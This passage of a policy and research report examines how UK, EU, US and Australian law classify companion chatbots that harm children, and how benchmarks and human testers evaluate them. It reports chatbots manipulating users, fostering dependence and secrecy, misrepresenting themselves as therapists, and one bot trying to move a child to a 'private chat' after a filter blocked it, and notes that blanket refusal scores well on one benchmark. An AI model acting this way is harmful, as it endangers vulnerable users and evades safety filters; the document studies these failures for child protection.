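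If someone uses a model to groom children, the platform can treat that person as the controller and infer a sexual purpose from the messages. The controller is harder to identify when a companion chatbot gradually starts sending sexual messages after months of conversation with a child. The company supplied the model, another user may have written the persona, and the child's replies helped to steer the conversation. Under Section 192, the platform must assume that someone controls the chatbot, but the section doesn't specify which of these people to choose, and perhaps none of them wanted the result. Winston Taylor suggests that intent is easier to infer behind a bot that follows fixed rules than behind an AI model with less predictable replies.

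Elsewhere, the *Online Safety Act 2023* treats whoever makes a generating tool available on a service as having control over what it generates. Under that rule, the company would have control over the output. But the rule applies only to two subsections on identifying a service's provider, so a platform cannot simply apply it to section 192.

The limits of the Act became obvious in early 2026, when Ofcom was investigating X over sexualised images that Grok, an AI system, had created. According to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, Ofcom continued that investigation but decided not to investigate xAI, which provided Grok as a separate app. Grok could generate images in both places, so the difference was whether the service fell under the Act.

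The Crime and Policing Act 2026 has since given ministers a way to close this gap by letting them extend the Online Safety Act to any internet service that can generate AI content. On 8 December, the government opened a consultation on how to use the power. DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), from the culture department, says the consultation will close on 26 January 2027, with regulations to follow later that year. The proposals also cover image generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. Companies that break the rules could face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For now, standalone chatbots that meet Ofcom's three conditions remain outside the Online Safety Act.

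The department observes that chatbots "talk to one person, in private, often for hours at a time". But Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* notes that the power is limited to illegal conduct. In the BBC's case of the 13-year-old, the chatbot's declarations of love and criticism of his parents would probably remain lawful. The regulations will also have to deal with intent, because extending the Act to private companions brings in more conversations that no human directs.

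A separate British plan would apply whether or not a chatbot produces illegal content. In June 2026, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the UK would bar under-18s from chatbots that primarily offer sexual or romantic role-play. According to CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026), other chatbots would have to restrict "intimate functionalities". Ministers would therefore judge some chatbots by their main purpose and others by what they can do, which should prevent a company from avoiding restrictions by calling its romantic chatbot a general assistant.

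Orrick's *The UK's Under-16 Social Media Ban* (2026) lists romantic AI companions next to contact from strangers, as separate items in the same government package. The government thus treats the two as related dangers without calling a chatbot a stranger. DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026) gives spring 2027 as the target for the package's first changes.

### The European Union: platforms, practices and consumers

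The Digital Services Act mainly regulates intermediaries, meaning companies that carry or host what other people provide. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on minors explain how platforms can meet their duty to protect children. They borrow the OECD's categories and mention chatbots under the heading of advanced technology, but this doesn't extend the Act to new companies. The guidelines are relevant to the chatbot My AI because it is part of Snapchat. A standalone companion like Replika, which does not pass content between users, is much harder to fit into the Act.

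Even for Snapchat, the published figures do not show how many people its chatbot, My AI, reaches. Snap reported 94.7 million average monthly users in the EU in mid-2025 but gave no separate figure for the chatbot.

A panel that the Commission's president set up to advise on age limits took a broader approach. *Child safety online*, by its co-chairs Fegert and Melchior (July 2026), uses the term "social media+" for services with content or features that may be risky for minors, including AI companions, social networks, app stores and some video games. It recommends restricting under-13s' access to these services until providers demonstrate that the services are safe by design. To restrict a chatbot, a regulator would not have to prove that it had harmed anyone or decide whether it was content or contact.

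This avoids the problem of classification but creates a very broad category. A video feed and an AI companion may both keep a child up at night, but showing that the companion is safe would require testing what it says to a child who confides in it. The recommendations are not law. Fegert and Melchior take sole responsibility for them and acknowledge that most minors have found ways around other countries' age bans.

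The AI Act comes closer to regulating how a chatbot treats its user. Article 5 prohibits AI systems from using purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a social or economic situation. Neither rule requires any single message to be harmful, so both could in principle apply to months of kind messages that isolate a user.

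SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC argue that AI companions break both rules but that enforcement would be difficult. The word "purposefully" is a smaller obstacle than it sounds, because the Commission's guidance ties it to the product's intended use. This avoids the inquiry into the developer's state of mind that complicates the British Act. The threshold of significant harm is a greater obstacle, because it is hard to decide when slowly growing dependence has become serious enough to meet it. The study's summary suggests that the threshold often excludes psychological harm, although its detailed analysis finds that such harm can count.

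The rule on vulnerability also leaves out people who are only temporarily vulnerable. A widower who starts talking to a companion chatbot the week after a funeral may be easy to exploit, but grief and loneliness alone do not put him in a protected group. Children are better protected because age is one of the listed grounds.

Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. This would help someone who believed a human was writing, but it would do little for the teenagers in the EU Kids Online interviews, who confided in chatbots because they knew the chatbots were not human.

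#### What BEUC's tests found

To see how the products behaved in practice, the researchers played three invented users over six weeks in December 2025 and January 2026. Each user talked to one chatbot in unscripted sessions of about half an hour.

| | Replika | Character.AI | My AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented user | Mark, who wanted a girlfriend | Maya, who sought advice on her mental health and an abusive relationship | Anna, a minor |
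| After the tester gave an age below the limit | Blocked the email address | Let the tester try again with a higher age | Let the tester try again with a higher age |
| Romance | Turned romantic and proposed dates | None from the "therapist" character, but emotionally intimate | Refused |
| Danger | Gave helplines for suicidal thoughts, but became more accepting of violence | Recognised abuse, but did not respond more urgently when a child was involved | Referred Anna to outside help, but sometimes ended the chat abruptly |
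| Commercial pressure | Promoted paid features during intimate conversations | Sent emails to bring Maya back | Little |

The three columns do not rank the companies fairly. Mark never talked to My AI and Anna never talked to Replika, so the tests cannot separate the product's effect from the user's. The summary also criticises Character.AI for sexualised content, but the therapist character Maya talked to avoided it. That criticism better fits the many romantic and sexual characters on the app's discovery page.

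The most interesting result for classification is that Replika's replies to Mark changed. It objected to explicit violence in early sessions, but when he later said in a romantic conversation that he sometimes wanted to beat women, it validated his feelings without challenging him. If the romantic context caused the change, a tester who sent that sentence to a new account would miss the failure. One invented user is too few to establish this, and Replika might have responded differently on another day.

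Maya's therapist chatbot sometimes claimed and sometimes denied that it was a real professional, and it promised to keep her conversations confidential despite signs of serious danger. Real therapists also promise confidentiality, but they have to break it in some emergencies. The harm came as much from the chatbot's false role as from its words, and consumer law already deals with sellers who misrepresent what they are.

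EU consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices. Character.AI once advertised "AI that feels alive", and researchers argue that such claims could mislead consumers. But the usual test is how a reasonably well-informed average consumer would react, and someone who depends on a companion chatbot may react very differently. A different standard can apply when a practice targets an identifiable vulnerable group. Investigators would then have to show whom the company was targeting, which is easier with an advertisement than with a private conversation.

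In May 2025, Italy's regulator used data protection law to fine Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million, partly because Luka lacked a legal basis for processing users' data and did not check their ages properly. The regulator did not have to prove that Replika had manipulated anyone, but a company could fix both faults and still run a companion that encourages dependence.

The researchers want the planned Digital Fairness Act to ban addictive features, exploitative personalisation and AI that impersonates licensed professionals. They also want the AI Act to recognise dependence and emotional manipulation as psychological harms. Because the Digital Fairness Act is not yet law, children do not currently have the protections proposed for it.

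### The United States: relationships, speech and products

California's and New York's legal definitions of a companion chatbot are close to the participant view because they depend on the relationship it can offer a user, not on a list of dangerous topics. California's SB 243, for example, covers AI systems that give adaptive, humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions.

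The exceptions determine how much these definitions cover. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, show that a few words could decide whether a law applies to ChatGPT. New York excludes tools "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency, research or technical help, while California excludes systems "used only for" such purposes. People also use ChatGPT for other things, so California's law appears to cover it, but New York's may not. Fraser and colleagues favour including general assistants because many of the most serious reported cases involved them. California's wording also fits the case of a teenager who uses ChatGPT as a boyfriend.

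California's law excludes standalone voice devices, so it probably would not cover the case of Alexa and the live plug. The exclusion makes sense for a law about relationships, but a state that wanted to prevent both kinds of harm would need another rule for cases like the plug.

These laws define chatbots by their relationship with the user, but their requirements mostly concern content and notices. New York and California both require companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, for example by referring users to crisis services. New York also requires them to remind users, at the start of a conversation and every three hours, that they are not talking to a human. California requires them to disclose this to children and to adults whom the chatbot might otherwise mislead, and to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material for minors. A chatbot could meet all of these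 requirements and still tell a lonely user that nobody else understands them.

Other states may choose different definitions. ITIF counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety by August 2026 and warned of a patchwork of laws that would be hard to comply with and would not protect children well. The difference between New York and California suggests this concern is reasonable, although ITIF's preferred measures, such as parental controls, would also need a definition of the products they cover.

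In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in October 2024, after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred her claims because users have a right to receive the chatbot's output. It compared its characters to those in video games and other expressive media.

In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the case. She was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together should count as speech. She also allowed product liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app's design, such as failing to check users' ages, rather than the ideas or expressions in it.

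In this ruling, the judge had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true, and did not decide whether the app had caused Sewell's death. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeal court ruled on either question.

The distinction between design and expression is also hard to apply to a persona. Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot to sound hurt whenever a user leaves, and it says, "I'll be so lonely tonight without you." Training it this way is a design choice, but the sentence expresses something, and the user would not have felt guilty without the words. If a higher court held that the output was protected speech, companies would have a strong reason to present design choices like this as expression. Calling the output content may therefore help a company defend it in the United States, a legal consequence that the content view does not have for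 a British helpline.

### Australia: one code for chatbots and pornography sites

Australia's code for designated internet services covers generative AI as well as pornography sites, file storage and pages that promote suicide. Industry bodies drafted it, but eSafety, the online safety regulator, approves and enforces it, with penalties of up to A$49.9 million. Companies must assess the risk that their systems will produce restricted material. If the risk is high, they must check users' ages and control access. If it is medium, they can do that or reduce the risk of harmful output.

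The code therefore uses a content category, but applies it to what a system could produce rather than to particular posts after they appear. This suits chatbots, because nobody can review their replies in advance. The code also covers private companion chatbots, because it doesn't use the British test of whether other users can see the output.

The code also covers more of the supply chain than the other laws do. Sites that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, must require their customers to follow the code and must provide a way to complain. This could help regulate companions that people build from openly available models, although a distributor cannot easily control a model once someone has downloaded it.

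Fraser and colleagues found few explicit measures in the code that address a user's relationship with a chatbot, though eSafety could add some through its guidance on risk assessment. Without them, a company could correctly rate its companion chatbot as low risk for sexual and violent material even if the chatbot discouraged users from seeing their friends.

In September 2026, the Australian Government published draft legislation for a broader digital duty of care. It is not yet law, and existing companion chatbots remain subject to the code.

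### A general duty of care

Fraser and colleagues compared the Australian code, the two American state laws and OpenAI's own policies. They sorted the measures into "locks and blocks", which restrict access or harmful output; relational measures, which address how a chatbot and its user interact; and accountability measures, which let regulators or users check what companies do. They judged Australia strongest on accountability, and OpenAI strongest on relational measures but weak on outside scrutiny. They disclose that one of the three researchers has an honorary advisory role with eSafety. They compared what the rules require, not whether children came to less harm under them, so a regime that looks complete might still work badly.

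The comparison suggests that a content category is the easiest to enforce. Regulators can list prohibited material, companies can test for it, and a court can examine what the chatbot produced. In Australia and Britain, its effect also depends on which services the law covers. The British Act's definition of a harmful message can cover what a private companion chatbot writes, but its definition of a regulated service excludes many of these chatbots.

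The participant view has worked for identifying products. California's definition, for example, can be applied without deciding what a language model is. Far fewer laws govern how a chatbot should behave within its relationship with a user, and the closest, Article 5 of the AI Act, applies only to significant harm. None of these laws makes the model itself responsible. Where the British Act requires a state of mind, it must be that of a person behind the bot, and the American and Australian rules place their duties on companies. This offers some reassurance to critics who fear that naming the model as a participant would excuse its maker, although a jury might still divide the blame differently.

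Product rules don't require anyone to establish intent or find a forbidden sentence, but violations are hard to prove. Someone has to show that a feature was defective or that it caused enough harm, often from private conversations and a company's internal documents. Fegert and Melchior propose making companies prove safety first, but that requires agreement on what a safe companion is.

Fraser and colleagues propose adding a general duty of care to cover what rules about known dangers miss. Companies would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and act in users' best interests, and completing a checklist would not be enough. In the BBC's case, a court could ask what the company knew about companions that turn children against their parents and what a reasonable company would have done. The court would not first have to decide whether criticism of a parent is harmful content.

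Companies would reasonably want to know in advance what such a duty required. Britain originally aimed for a broad duty of care for online platforms, but pressure for clarity turned it into fairly specific rules, and companies that follow them gain protection from liability. Fraser and colleagues would limit their proposed duty with established legal ideas such as reasonableness, and would have regulators and industry develop guidance together, but they leave the details for later work. Until those are settled, a company could not be sure whether offering a companion that is available at any hour meets the duty or breaches it.

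## What reclassification would change in evaluation

A company with a duty to take reasonable care would have to test its chatbot, and what it tested would depend on how it classified the harm. *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* describes tests that KORA, a child-safety benchmark project, ran on 11 apps. In one exchange, an AI model playing a lonely 10-year-old said that nobody understood her, and the app replied, "No judging, no leaving, ever. Secret's safe with me." The table shows what a tester would measure under each classification.

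| View | What the tester scores | Question about this app | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | One reply | Does the reply break a rule? | The share of replies that break it |
| Participant | One conversation, or a history with one user | Does the chatbot draw the child away from other people over time? | The share of conversations or users in which this happens |
| Product | A design choice, compared across versions | Does the app still promise secrecy after the company changes its instructions? | The difference between the two versions |

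Output-level evaluation scores single replies, and conversation-level evaluation scores whole conversations or a series of conversations with the same user. Testers can combine the units, for example by comparing two versions of an app on whole conversations. But testers who have scored only single replies cannot work out what happened to any one user.

### From one reply to a whole conversation

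A chatbot that rarely breaks a rule can still break it in many conversations. Suppose each reply breaks the rule with probability p, and that no reply affects any other. The chance that one reply is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that all n replies in a conversation are clean is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one breach is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.001 and a conversation has 200 replies, the result is about 18%. A company could truthfully say that 99.9% of its chatbot's replies passed, even though nearly one in five of these 200-reply conversations contained a failure. After 20 such conversations, a user would have a 98% chance of having seen at least one failure.

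In a real conversation, the model generates each reply from what came before, so the replies are not independent. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with AnthroBench, which measures humanlike behaviour such as claiming to have feelings or a childhood. Models that behaved this way in one reply were more likely to do so in the next. The first reply may have caused the second, or a user who kept asking personal questions could have prompted both, but in either case the replies are not independent.

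Suppose a breach raises the chance of another in the next reply to one half, while the average rate stays at one breach per thousand replies. Breaches then come in runs of two on average, and only about 10% of 200-reply conversations contain any. Fewer users encounter a breach than if breaches were independent, but those who do encounter more of them on average.

The next table shows hypothetical results for 1,000 users who each receive 200 replies. In every row, 200 of the 200,000 replies break a rule, so an output-level test would score every row at 99.9%.

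| How the breaches fall | Users affected | Breaches for each affected user |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | About 181 | Usually one |
| In ten users' conversations | 10 | 20 |
| In one user's conversations | 1 | 200 |

Which row is worst depends on the breach. One set of self-harm instructions can be enough to injure someone, so the first row would be the most alarming. A single remark that friends can't be trusted probably does little, but 200 of them might persuade a lonely teenager. A company could tell these cases apart by reporting how breaches are spread across users. It can work this out from its own records, but outsiders usually can't.

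The formula doesn't help when p is zero, because the result is then zero however long the conversation lasts. The sentence that kept people talking in De Freitas's experiment, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", breaks no rule in the hazard lists, so a chatbot could send it at every goodbye and still get a perfect score. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the same point about the death of Sewell Setzer III in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, writing that an interaction can end in harm without any single turn crossing a safety threshold. They worked from public reports, so this is a claim about what a reply-by-reply test could miss, not a finding that every message he received was harmless.

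*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot for people with eating disorders that followed fixed rules rather than using a language model. Its operators suspended it after users said it had repeatedly recommended losing weight, restricting calories and weighing themselves often. Many dieting websites give the same advice, but it was dangerous here because the chatbot repeated it to people with eating disorders. A reviewer who saw one tip without knowing who received it would have no reason to suspect that danger.

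### Tests that score single replies

Output-level tests are quick to run and easy to repeat, because every model gets the same prompts. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and Afroogh, 2025) used 200 prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, covering ages 7 to 12 and 13 to 17, and graded refusals from 0 to 5. Refusing is usually right when a child asks for something dangerous, but it is a poor response to a child who says she is lonely, so tests of companionship need a different standard.

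*INTIMA* sorts the traits of chatbot replies into those that reinforce companionship and those that maintain boundaries. Its 368 prompts are based on Reddit users' accounts of their relationships with chatbots. Replies from Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4, all models from 2025 or earlier, showed more reinforcing traits than boundary-maintaining ones. Qwen-3 alone labelled the replies, so the results depend heavily on how it classified them.

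Some of the labels are hard to apply without the rest of the conversation. *INTIMA*'s label for keeping users engaged covers follow-up questions, but Egal and Taskin wanted a chatbot to ask an open follow-up question when a child hinted at abuse. "What happened then?" could serve either purpose, depending on what the child had just said and whether the chatbot asks it every time someone tries to leave.

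*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest differences between models. It sent 500 prompts to seven models and used three of them to judge all the replies. Failure rates ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58% for GPT-5.4. These totals combine two different problems. In four of the twelve categories, a child is talking to the AI, and in the other eight, someone wants its help to exploit children. Claude Fable 5 failed on almost no prompts in several exploitation categories, but on 17% of those about emotional dependency. GPT-5.5, which did much better than GPT-5.4 overall, failed on 44% of the dependency prompts.

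Some harms of attachment are visible in a single reply. In one *CAREBench* prompt, a child's parents have taken away the phone the child used to talk to a chatbot friend. Kimi K2 Thinking replied that it would be waiting on any "library computer, school tablet, borrowed laptop". The content view can therefore cover such harms, provided that the rules describe them.

But *CAREBench* also rewards blanket refusal. When Krishna-Kumar and colleagues answered every prompt with "Sorry, I cannot help with that request", the judges accepted 99.9% of the replies. A child who confides in a chatbot and gets that answer may feel worse, as one of Chandra's respondents did after an unexplained refusal. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues leave excessive refusal to other tests and acknowledge that a single-turn benchmark misses risks that emerge gradually.

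### Simulated users

A conversation-level test needs someone to play the user, and researchers usually use another model. AnthroBench uses Gemini 1.5 Pro to play a user who wants, for example, friendship or career advice. Ibrahim and colleagues generated 960 five-turn conversations with each of four models from 2024 and checked them for 14 humanlike behaviours. For nine of the behaviours, at least half the instances first appeared after the opening turn, so a one-reply test would have missed those instances.

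The researchers then tested whether people notice these behaviours. They randomly assigned 1,101 adults to talk to one of two versions of Gemini, one very humanlike and the other much less so. Participants rated the first version 4 out of 5 for humanlikeness and the second 3.25. AnthroBench therefore measures something that users notice, although people can find a chatbot humanlike without being harmed.

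The users in AnthroBench don't put pressure on the chatbot. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who become more attached with every message. Its four invented adults, including a widowed retiree and a computer science student, each begin with small talk or an ordinary request. Over up to 12 turns, the simulated user increasingly treats the chatbot as a person, expresses affection for it, relies on it for decisions, or does all three. In a control condition, the same user does none of these.

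The researchers held 800 conversations with eight models that were free to consumers in April 2026. A judge scored each reply from 0 (keeping boundaries) to 3 (actively encouraging the attachment). When users applied all three kinds of pressure, six models scored significantly higher than in the control conversations. By the twelfth turn, Gemini 3 Flash and the two Grok models averaged above 1.5, while the two Claude models stayed below 0.5. Large and small models from the same company behaved more like each other than like models of similar size from other companies, which suggests that training choices matter more than size.

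*CoMPASS* shows how models respond to a user who keeps escalating, but it does not measure how often real users escalate. None of its four users is a child. Singh and colleagues excluded children because judging replies to a child would have required a different standard, making the four users harder to compare.

A simulated user who escalates no matter what the chatbot says can't show whether a better reply would have changed the conversation. In *CompanionBench*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on real users' messages and made it open up only when the chatbot responded well. One simulated user says she is terrified of getting married. If the chatbot reassures her that such fears are normal and that she will be very happy, she withdraws, because she is tired of hearing that she is overthinking it. If it recognises that she is afraid of losing control of her life, she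 says more.

Liu and colleagues tested 28 chatbots in 20-turn conversations in Chinese and English. Models built for role-play ranked near the bottom, and the most common failure was offering warmth in place of real support. These results are useful evidence against judging companions by how caring they sound. But a high score in *CompanionBench* means a chatbot is good company, while a high score in *CoMPASS* means it encourages attachment. A chatbot that got a lonely user to confide more deeply might do well on the first test and badly on the second. Under the participant view, testers would evaluate the relationship, but they would still have to decide what a good one looks like.

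All these tests depend on how realistic the simulated user is. *SimulatorArena* (2025) finds that simulated users are often wordier and more polite than real ones. Children are probably harder to imitate. For *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), three people rated 100 messages from a model playing a child aged 7 to 11, and judged that 70% were clearly childlike, 26% had minor problems and 4% were not childlike at all. Even if a simulated question is convincing, a real child might not ask it, or might not still be in the conversation five turns later.

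The conversations are also much shorter than the months that R and the boy in the BBC's case spent on Character.AI. Researchers can partly make up for this by starting the test partway through a conversation. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) includes 100 four-turn conversations in which a safe response depends on what came before. Even the best model often received negative scores under relational pressure. Four turns are enough to test whether a model takes the history into account, but not whether its behaviour changes over a month.

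A model may also suspect that it is being tested, which fixed content cannot do. However, Singh and colleagues saw no sign of such suspicion in the replies they collected.

### Adults posing as children

Human testers avoid some of these problems. For ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, adult researchers working with Heat Initiative, another child-safety group, opened Character.AI accounts for five invented children aged 12 to 15. They picked ten popular bots to suit each child's interests, such as a *Star Wars* character or an art teacher, and told every bot the child's age. After 15 minutes with each of the 50 bots, they continued with the 26 whose replies included ideas and questions. In about 50 hours, they recorded 669 harmful replies, or roughly one every four and a half minutes.

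| Category | Harmful replies | Examples from the coding list |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | Flirting, excessive praise, offering gifts, hiding the relationship from parents |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | Claiming to be human, asking for more time together, undermining trust in parents |
| Violence, harm to self and harm to others | 98 | Threatening to use weapons, promoting drug use |
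| Mental health risks | 58 | Unqualified advice, discussing or recommending medication |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 | Using hateful language, failing to challenge stereotypes |

Many of the signs in the first category are based on how human groomers behave. In one chat, a bot playing a 21-year-old man tried to begin a sexual scene with "Olivia", who had said she was 12. When Character.AI's filter blocked the message, the bot pressed her to move to a "private chat", although the chat was already private. ParentsTogether Action compares this to a predator who moves a child from a monitored website to a secret channel. The messages are alike, but unlike a predator, the bot had no secrecy to gain from the move. It may simply have reproduced a pattern from its training text.

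Other signs of grooming, such as excessive praise, transfer less well to chatbots. Chatbots praise nearly everyone, so if praise counts as a sign of grooming, the grooming count could rise whenever a company made its chatbot more flattering. That increase might be worth knowing about, but it would be better to record it under flattery.

The testers also borrowed the idea of grooming, which develops over a conversation, but counted single replies. The total doesn't show whether the 296 replies came from most of the bots or only a few, or who started the behavior. In one bad reply, the art teacher bot introduced the secrecy by offering Olivia a drawing lesson if she promised not to tell her classmates. In another, a homework bot agreed to pretend to be a school friend so that a 14-year-old boy's parents wouldn't worry, but the tester posing as the boy had suggested it.

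The testers dropped the duller bots and sometimes raised sensitive subjects themselves, so the test is poor evidence of how often children come across such replies. Character.AI has also since banned open-ended chat for under-18s. But the test is very good evidence that the bots would do these things with accounts registered to children, because the researchers published the full transcripts. Anyone can count the replies again by conversation or by who began the exchange.

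Human testers can also notice how a conversation affects them. All the researchers said they had felt some compulsion to continue longer than they intended. A simulated child cannot report such an effect, although adults paid to look for harm are hardly typical users either.

### Who judges the conversation

Model judges can read thousands of conversations, but their standards may differ. Singh and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 score every reply in *CoMPASS*. The two judges ranked the eight chatbots in almost the same order, but on 10 of 24 planned comparisons they disagreed about whether user pressure had significantly raised a chatbot's score. Claude gave the lowest score to 52% of replies and GPT-5.2 to only 9%, so GPT-5.2's scores were fairly bad even for the control conversations. By Claude's scores, the worst chatbot encouraged attachment 7.1 times as much as the best,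 compared with only 2.4 times by GPT-5.2's.

The ranking is therefore much more reliable than the size of the gaps. Claude Sonnet 4 also played the user, and two Claude models came out best, which is another reason for caution. However, GPT-5.2 produced a similar ranking, so simple favouritism is an unlikely explanation. In *CompanionBench*, Liu and colleagues address this risk by excluding any judge from the same family as the chatbot under test, then correcting for how harsh the remaining judges are.

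The pass mark also affects how results are interpreted. Cohere Labs' *Talking to a 4-Year-Old* tests AI companions for young children in 23 languages. The best model passed only 38% of the items, but its average score was 4.02 out of 5. A newspaper could fairly describe these results as a failure or as quite good.

Human judges do not remove the problem. Egal and Taskin each scored 30 chatbot replies to five disclosures of abuse that they had invented. They agreed on all 24 replies to four of the messages but on none of the six replies to the fifth, which was about a friend's abuse, and had to settle those scores by discussion. The replies to that message also received nearly all of the better scores, so the researchers' evidence that chatbots recognise a friend's abuse is less secure than their evidence that chatbots overlook a child's own.

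### Comparing versions of a product

Supporters of the product view would want to test features of an app that its replies don't reveal. KORA tests apps in two parts, which it describes as what an app says and what it does. In the first part, a simulated child holds 104 conversations with each app, covering 26 risks. In the second, researchers make 22 checks of features such as the sign-up process, privacy policy and account settings, and compare a child's account with an adult's.

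Of the 1,144 conversations, 47% failed, and no app earned an A. The apps did better on the design checks than in the conversations, so an inspector who looked only at the settings would have overrated them. But the design checks also found that eight of the 11 apps gave children no real way to report abuse to an authority that could act, a problem that conversations could have missed.

The most informative product test changes one thing and repeats the measurement. In *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, Herlin reports that KORA tested each model once normally and once after telling it that it was talking to a child of a particular age. Every model improved when told the age, by 26 points on average but by only 14 on psychological and emotional safety. An app that knows a child's age but doesn't tell the model therefore makes its chatbot less safe than it could be. The company is responsible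 for that failure, which a score for a single reply would not reveal.

Developers can use the same method on their own products. KORA describes how Pebble, one of the companies using its benchmark, rewrote its chatbot's instructions and reran the test to see whether the changes worked. Pebble also switched model suppliers, partly because of the results.

A comparison between two models that differ in many ways is harder to interpret. Kaun (2026) summarises tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which sent ChatGPT prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drugs. After OpenAI released GPT-5, the share of harmful responses rose from 43% to 53%. The figure for follow-up prompts, presumably offers to continue the conversation, rose from 9% to 99%. On the content view, only the first increase would matter. The second is much larger and looks like a deliberate design choice,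 though Kaun's slides cannot show that it made anyone talk for longer.

Scores can also go down again. Herlin found a gain of nearly 40 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, but two later models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4, did worse. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested, and a company could accidentally undo the improvement in its next update.

In Herlin, how often a model avoided acting like a human companion barely predicted its overall safety score, while how often it suggested involving a parent, teacher or other trusted adult predicted the score well. This is awkward for the view that chatbots would be safer if they seemed less human. But the link with trusted adults may be partly circular, if the judge gave better marks to replies that mentioned one. The overall score also covers risks such as cheating on homework, for which a humanlike manner hardly matters. On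 parasocial attachment, where it might matter more, Herlin reports an average score of just 27%.

### Survey questions that would record a chatbot

Tests can show what a chatbot does, but researchers have to ask children how often they experience it. The existing European questions are mostly about what "someone" or "people" did, so a child has to decide whether a chatbot counts. The questions below avoid this by naming the chatbot. A child who answers yes to the first would answer the others about the most upsetting occasion.

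| Question | Possible answers | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| In the past 12 months, has anything a chatbot or AI character wrote, said or showed you bothered or upset you? | Never; once; a few times; every month; every week | How often it happens |
| What was it about? (Tick all that apply) | Sex; love or romance; hurting yourself or others; food or weight; insults; keeping secrets; not wanting you to leave; something else | What the AI said |
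| How did that part of the chat start? | I asked for it; the chatbot brought it up; it built up slowly; I don't know | Who began |
| How long had you been using that chatbot? | It was the first time; days; weeks; months | The history |
| What happened afterwards? (Tick all that apply) | Nothing; I stopped using it; I found it hard to stop; I did what it suggested; I felt bad for more than a day; I told a person | What followed |
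| Which app was it, and what age did the app think you were? | Name of the app; age; I don't know | The product |

Katarina felt that someone was answering her, and Marika confided in something "not alive", but both could answer these questions without deciding what a chatbot is. Researchers should also ask children the same questions about people they know only online. They could then compare how often each kind of conversation upsets children and what happens afterwards, the comparison most needed in the dispute over categories.

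The first question would miss some of the most important cases. A teenager who slowly stops seeing friends because a chatbot is easier company may never feel upset by it. To find these cases, a survey would have to include questions for every regular user about time with friends, sleep and difficulty stopping, even if nothing had bothered them. The answers still could not show that the chatbot was the cause. Asking the same children again some months later would help but, as with heavy use in the trials, would not prove it.

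Some children won't know what they were talking to. If a human groomer has a model write the messages, the child would report talking to a person, and a child might mistake a chatbot in a social app for another user. An answer option of "I couldn't tell whether it was a person" would at least keep these cases separate.

Before replacing the old wording, researchers could measure how much it misses. They could randomly give half of the children a question about sexual messages from "someone" and the other half a question about messages from "a person or a chatbot". If both halves reported such messages at about the same rate, the old surveys would have missed few children who received them. If the second half reported them at a much higher rate, contact-risk totals would have left out a growing share of what happens to children online. Interviewers should also talk the questions through with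 children first, since a 9-year-old may not understand "AI character" the way an adult intends.

### A test of the taxonomy itself

Researchers could test the rival classifications by measuring how consistently people apply them. Suppose they collect 200 incidents with transcripts and randomly assign helpline workers to two groups. One group classifies the incidents under the current 4Cs, and the other uses a revised scheme in which a conversation with a chatbot can count as contact. Two people in each group independently classify every incident, and the researchers compare the two groups' rates of agreement.

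Raw agreement is misleading, because people sometimes agree by luck. If two workers each put half of the incidents under content and half under contact at random, they will agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the workers agree on 70% of incidents and chance would produce 50% agreement, kappa is 0.20 divided by 0.50, or 0.40, meaning they achieved 40% of the agreement possible beyond chance. A scheme with more categories might produce only 65% agreement and still be more reliable. If chance would produce just 25% agreement under that scheme, its kappa is 0.40 divided by 0.75, or 0.53.

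With 200 incidents, the first kappa would have a margin of error of about 0.13. The test could not reliably distinguish 0.40 from 0.53, so the researchers would need several hundred more incidents or a larger difference.

Kappa can also be low when a category is rare, even if labellers almost always agree. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two people labelled 300 records of how organisations responded to AI failures. On one category, they agreed 97% of the time, yet kappa was only 0.17. Nearly all of that agreement was on records that did not belong in the category, and only one record got the label from both people. If only a handful of the 200 incidents involved a chatbot that behaved like a groomer, the test would show little about whether workers could recognise one. The researchers should deliberately include many such cases, along with easy ones such as a false homework answer.

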